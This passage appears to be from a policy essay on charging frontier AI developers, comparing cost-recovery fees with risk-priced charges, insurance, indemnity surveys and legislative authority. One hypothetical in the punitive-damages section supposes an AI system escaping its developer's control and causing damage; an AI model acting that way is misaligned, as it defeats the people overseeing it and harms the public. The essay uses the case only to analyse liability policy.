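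Whether the rate was wrong would depend on the purpose of the fund. If the levy were meant only to cover safety assessments, and it raised $100 million a year when the assessments cost $60 million, developers could reasonably complain that they were paying $40 million too much. If the levy were meant to match expected harm, the surplus would not be an overcharge, but lawmakers would need an estimate of that harm to justify a rate of 0.05 percent.

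### The limits in the wording

| Charge | What fixes the total? | What fixes each payer's share? | Does the bill fall if the payer becomes safer? | What would count as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE assessment | The cost of administering the Act | "Pro rata shares", with no base named | It depends on the base | Collecting more or less than administration costs |
| FRONTIER Act registration fee | The cost of administering registration | Not specified | Probably not | Collecting more or less than registration costs |
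| Proposed AI charter fee | Apparently the new authority's budget | Not specified | Unclear | Collecting more or less than the authority needs |
| EU platform supervision fee | The Commission's estimated costs | Mainly users, up to 0.05 percent of worldwide profit | Not directly | Misjudging the costs, or miscounting users |

Neither American text would let officials use the fee to charge developers for catastrophic risk. New York's assessment exists to "defray the operating expenses" of the regulator. The department could choose a base that made riskier developers pay a larger share, but it could not collect $500 million on the grounds that this was the expected harm.

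The FRONTIER Act's wording has a similar limit. In the telephone subsidy case, the Supreme Court treated an instruction to collect "sufficient" contributions as setting a maximum as well as a minimum. A court might well read the Act's phrase "sufficient to offset the expenses" the same way. The Court's 2026 tariff ruling would make it hard for the Commerce Department to avoid this limit by relying on its general power to regulate.

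Suppose tests showed that one developer's newest model was ten times as likely as its predecessor to help someone make a biological weapon. New York's office might hire two specialists to follow the matter, for a total of $500,000 a year. If five developers shared the office's costs equally, each would pay another $100,000 a year, including the four whose models had not changed.

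## What it would take for a frontier AI charge to price catastrophic risk

A fee that only covers a regulator's costs could still, by coincidence, equal the expected harm from a developer's models. Working out what that would require takes no forecast, only division. Suppose an AI regulator spends $100 million a year, the sum in an early draft of the federal bill, and five developers share the cost equally. Each pays $20 million, which equals the expected uncompensated harm only at these probabilities:

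| Uncompensated harm from one catastrophe | Break-even probability per developer per year | Average wait with five such developers |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 percent | 10 years |
| $100 billion | 0.02 percent | 1,000 years |
| $1 trillion | 0.002 percent | 10,000 years |

These figures are illustrative. The assumed budget and number of developers determine only the size of each developer's bill. With ten developers, each would pay $10 million and the break-even probabilities would halve, even though no developer's models had become safer.

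Under the equal split, developers pay the wrong amounts if their risks differ. Suppose one of the five has a 0.05 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and the others have a 0.0125 percent chance each. The fees add up to the right total of $100 million, but the most dangerous developer pays $20 million instead of $50 million, and the others each pay $7.5 million too much.

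The calculation also assumes that the developer pays victims nothing. That is doubtful for the smallest harm in the table, because a large developer could afford $1 billion in damages. If a developer could pay $20 billion towards a $100 billion catastrophe, the break-even probability for the remaining $80 billion would be 0.025 percent.

The table is most useful for showing what someone has to believe to think the fee is too low. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as predicting a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades. Spread evenly over 30 years and five developers, that is about 0.07 to 0.15 percent a year each. Even if extinction counted as only $1 trillion of harm, each developer would owe between $700 million and $1.5 billion a year. Someone who put the yearly chance of a $1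 trillion catastrophe at one in a million per developer would set the charge at $1 million and think the $20 million fee is far too high.

### Trout's government indemnity

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a fee that would depend on such probabilities. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to buy a government indemnity against disasters too large for private insurers to cover. Trout would measure size by "effective compute", the number of computing operations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training method. A developer that learned to train the same model with half the operations would therefore owe the same fee.

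A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, would estimate how much damage various disasters would do. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. The fee scale would stay fixed between surveys, and a developer could train a new frontier model only if it had taken part in the latest survey.

Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which experts were accurate, so Trout would reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 40 percent of the experts put the chance of some disaster above 1 in 1,000, but the group had predicted on average that only 20 percent would, those 40 percent earn a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement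 with it than other people do, so an expert usually does best by answering sincerely. This works only if the expert believes that most of the others are sincere too.

A developer has a reason to understate the danger, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests making the survey rewards very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second option may instead tempt a developer to exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. Trout also suggests choosing mostly independent experts, fining developers heavily for collusion and rewarding whistleblowers.

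Suppose the surveyed experts estimate a 1 in 5,000 chance that a planned model will cause a $100 billion uninsurable disaster, so the fee is $20 million. The developer can halve that chance by spending $6 million on security and testing. If the experts agree that these safeguards work, buying them lowers the fee by $10 million, so the developer does. It might also decide to train a smaller model, or none.

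This depends on whether the fee responds to safeguards, which the proposal leaves unclear. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, and his sample survey question is about the danger of a model of a given size. Yet he criticises the government's old nuclear indemnity fee for depending only on a reactor's power. A fee based only on compute would have the same defect, since a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by spending the $6 million. Trout mentions individual fees, so the survey would presumably also have to cover each developer's safeguards. That would take much more of the experts' time and require developers to reveal more about how they work.

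Charging once for each training run is also a limitation, because a developer that has already paid cannot reduce the charge by restricting who can use the model.

The government would spend some of the revenue on safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. Developers would choose which projects to support, and each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave a project $1 million each, it would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government, whereas the government would add nothing if one developer gave the full $4 million. The formula favours research that helps several developers but that no single developer has enough reason to fund.

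Trout's fee is a risk-priced premium for disasters that the government could pay for. He acknowledges that no government could pay for human extinction, so the fee for that risk is really a corrective charge.

### Near misses and private insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues instead, in Trout's summary, that courts should award punitive damages for harms correlated with uninsurable risks. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that one in every 10,000 such incidents would turn into a $1 trillion catastrophe. The court would add $100 million to the damages. Over 10,000 incidents, developers would pay an extra $1 trillion, the full cost of the catastrophe, most of it while they were still solvent.

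Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Juries' estimates of the correlation would vary widely, and a developer might save more money by hiring better lawyers than by improving its safeguards. Despite these serious problems, Weil's approach would give a court an actual incident to examine and, like ordinary liability, would reward precautions that no official could see. Its greatest weakness is that it would charge nothing for a catastrophe that came without warning.

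Private insurers can price some of the risk below these extremes. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to cover a developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. At that price, $20 million would buy between $200 million and $333 million of cover. He expects most insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million. He would still require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover, forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries, and encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

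Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe how the layers might fit together. Private insurers would pay first, and an industry mutual and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster occurs, would add more cover. The government would pay for the largest losses. They think private markets could stretch to the low tens of billions of dollars, and they class losses above about $50 billion as all but uninsurable. In return for its promise, the government could demand better security, more transparency and contributions to the cost. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.)

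This government backstop would price catastrophic risk only if contributions rose and fell with the risk each developer posed. Otherwise it could end up like the American terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made the insured less careful.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates a public backstop as having the most capacity for extreme losses but the weakest near-term political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one. It also predicts that a backstop will become plausible only once the market has enough incident data. That may well be realistic, but a government that waits for a disaster will probably design its backstop in a hurry, when insurers are withdrawing and promising to cover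 losses without charging for it looks most attractive.

### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale of $100 billion, so there is no record from which to calculate a price. Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem and seem to have estimated the risk fairly well. Trout cites a 1981 study that used insurance premiums to infer how often insurers expected a reactor's core to suffer serious damage. The premiums implied about one such accident in 400 reactor-years, whereas a government study had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

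This result is encouraging but covers only part of the problem. Core damage is much more common than a disaster for the public, as Three Mile Island showed, so the result does not confirm anyone's estimate of the worst accidents. The insurers' usual surcharge for uncertainty may also have brought their implied figure closer to the truth by luck. Reactors also change slowly, whereas Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, and that useful data from insurance claims can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. Trout and colleagues would rely more on testing each system than on past losses.

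Insurers have also missed some dangers completely. Before 2001 they typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but many property insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily on business interruption cover. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought of, even with little data, but fail badly with one they have not. An AI charge would probably have the same weakness, whoever set it.

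Without a record, experts can also disagree by orders of magnitude. Suppose three of them put the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The corresponding yearly charges would be $100 million, $1 million and $10,000. A regulator that averaged the three probabilities would charge about $34 million, while one that used the middle estimate would charge $1 million. The Bayesian Truth Serum would not resolve the disagreement, because it rewards sincere opinions and all three experts may be sincere.

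Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, regards both the probability and the severity of AI harms as indeterminate, which would make any single figure misleading. A government still has to choose a figure, because charging nothing sets the price at zero. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a government unsure of the right rate can err on the low side, which limits the damage from overcharging and still raises revenue. But a very low charge would give developers little reason to reduce risk. If the charge were $10,000 a year, a developer that halved its risk would save $5,000, which would not pay for a day of serious testing.

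Crude pricing can still do some good. Trout argues that insurers who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one can at least charge more for larger operations, which would discourage developers from expanding too fast. That is reasonable, but as with any average charge, careful and careless developers of the same size would pay the same amount.

### What developers know and what they can pay

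Developers know more about their models than officials do, and a charge that fell when a model looked safe would give them a reason to hide bad results. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for systems that do well on public safety tests, but warn that firms might pass the tests while barely changing the risk.

A regulator could charge a high rate until a developer proved that it deserved a lower one. Suppose the standard charge is $50 million, falling to $10 million if outside examiners with full access find strong safeguards. A safe developer would let the examiners in to save $40 million, and one that refused would pay the full charge. This would work only if the examiners could detect hidden problems, and nobody yet knows how often they would.

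Some developers may sincerely misjudge the danger. Trout argues that the most successful developers are probably those that underestimate the risks most, since more worried competitors hold back. A charge or compulsory insurance corrects for this misjudgment better than liability alone. Suppose a developer could afford to pay for a $20 billion accident. Independent experts put the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000, but the developer believes it is one in a million. Under liability alone, it would expect halving the risk to save it only $10,000 a year. If it had to buy insurance priced on the experts' estimate, halving the risk would save it $1 million a year, whatever its managers believed.

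Some harms, such as a severe pandemic, are too large for even the richest company to pay for. In mid-2025 Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion liability, but that many AI startups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic because they might be able to raise the money from investors. Such judgements date quickly, since OpenAI then expected its revenue to more than triple in a year. But Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. If a developer's model had a 1 in 500,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss would be $20 million a year.

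A large developer could easily pay that much every year. But if the probability were much higher, at 0.07 percent, the charge would be $7 billion a year, nearly twice OpenAI's revenue in 2024. If that estimate is right, a developer that can't earn enough to pay should probably stop, unless its models bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them. Trout mentions such benefits as a reason to keep premiums affordable. He also doubts that raising a liability cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful.

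The revenue might not reach the victims either, since they might live in other countries. Tran also questions whether governments should use public money to underwrite private technological risk when the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines. A fee that matched the risk would answer part of that objection.

### The case for safety rules and a fee that pays for enforcement

A legislature could avoid most of these problems by ordering developers to take certain precautions and charging them only for the inspectors. It would still have to judge whether the rules were worth their cost, but it wouldn't need to put a price on each developer's danger. Suppose better enforcement lowered the combined yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent. It would prevent $200 million of expected harm a year, twice the cost of a $100 million regulator. The regulator would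 be worth its budget if it lowered the chance by 0.1 percentage points, whether the starting point was 0.5 percent or 5 percent. (This leaves out what developers spend to comply.)

Rules also deal with competition between developers better than charges do. Suppose a month of extra testing would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but a developer that delayed its release would lose $300 million of sales to a rival. Even under a perfect corrective charge, testing would save the developer only $50 million, so it would release the model on time. Most of the lost sales would go to the rival, so they would not be a loss to the country. If a rule required every developer to spend the same month testing, none would fall behind the others. Trout now thinks the race for market share and similar pressures may matter at least as much as developers' inability to pay, which he had earlier treated as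 the main problem. If he is right, the case for rules is stronger than the usual formula implies.

Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates advanced AI. A fee that raised $100 million would pay for ten offices with that budget. Their staff could develop the tests that any risk charge would need.

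A charge could reduce two weaknesses of rules. Rules can require only the precautions that officials already know about, and in a field this new the best ones may not exist yet. A developer that obeys every rule also pays nothing for the danger that remains. Some economists and lawyers hope that insurers would fill this gap. Trout takes seriously the worry that effective private oversight could stop governments from building their own expertise, though he notes that insurers have sometimes developed safety measures that governments later required.

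Rules and an enforcement fee therefore look like the better place to start. A risk charge would become more useful once independent examiners could reliably tell safer developers from more dangerous ones, even if they still disagreed about how large the risk was in absolute terms.

### Two lines on one bill

One statute could impose both charges, as long as it calculated them separately. Suppose a developer is one of five that share a $100 million regulatory budget equally. It also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, of which it could pay $10 billion. Its bill would have a line of $20 million for regulation and a line of $9 million for risk, and the two would respond to different events:

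| Event | Regulation line | Risk line |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $20 million | $9 million |
| The developer halves its risk | $20 million | $4.5 million |
| The regulator's budget rises by half | $30 million | $9 million |
| One of the other developers closes | $25 million | $9 million |
| New evidence doubles the estimated probability | $20 million | $18 million |

Combining the two lines would hide the reward for safety, as the chemical plant's single bill does, and would make errors in either amount harder to find.

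The two lines could have different charge bases. Faivre and Cen suggest that a charge to fund oversight could depend on the scale or type of activity that creates the oversight work, such as the computing power used in frontier training. A corrective charge should depend on something closely tied to the harm that the developer can still reduce. For frontier AI, that might be outside examiners' findings multiplied by a measure of how widely people use the model.

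The regulator should not keep the revenue from the risk charge, because it might then exaggerate the danger whenever its budget was short. The revenue could go to the Treasury or into a fund for victims, and a separate body could set the rate. The law should also exclude from the charge any harm that the developer's insurance already covers.

A cautious legislature could begin by listing the risk charge on each developer's bill without collecting it. After a few years, officials would know how much the estimates varied from year to year and whether safer developers received lower ones. This would test the pricing but not its effect on safety, because developers would have little reason to change their behaviour in the meantime, except to prepare for the charge.

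### Who could authorise a risk charge

Under American federal law, an agency with only cost-recovery authority almost certainly could not add a charge for catastrophic risk on its own. Courts have held that the general fee statute limits fees to the value of what the payer receives, that an instruction to collect a "sufficient" amount also sets a maximum, and that a power to regulate does not by itself include a power to tax. None of those rulings concerned AI, and a court might read a differently worded law more generously. But an agency that relied on a more generous reading could have to refund years of payments.

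A regulator could at most shift more of its own costs onto riskier developers, and only if its statute left the charge base open, as New York's does.

Congress could expressly authorise the risk charge without setting the rate itself. The law would need to give the agency clear guidance, such as which harms to count, how to estimate them and what to deduct. A maximum rate would make the law easier to defend. If Congress adopted Trout's survey, an official should review the results and set the rate, because a law that let developers and outside experts determine a tax directly would invite a legal challenge.

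Calling the risk charge a tax might help it pass. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can approve major tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The Senate's rules generally exclude provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is incidental to their purpose, which would probably rule out most safety requirements. Congress might therefore have to pass the risk charge in one bill and the safety rules in another.
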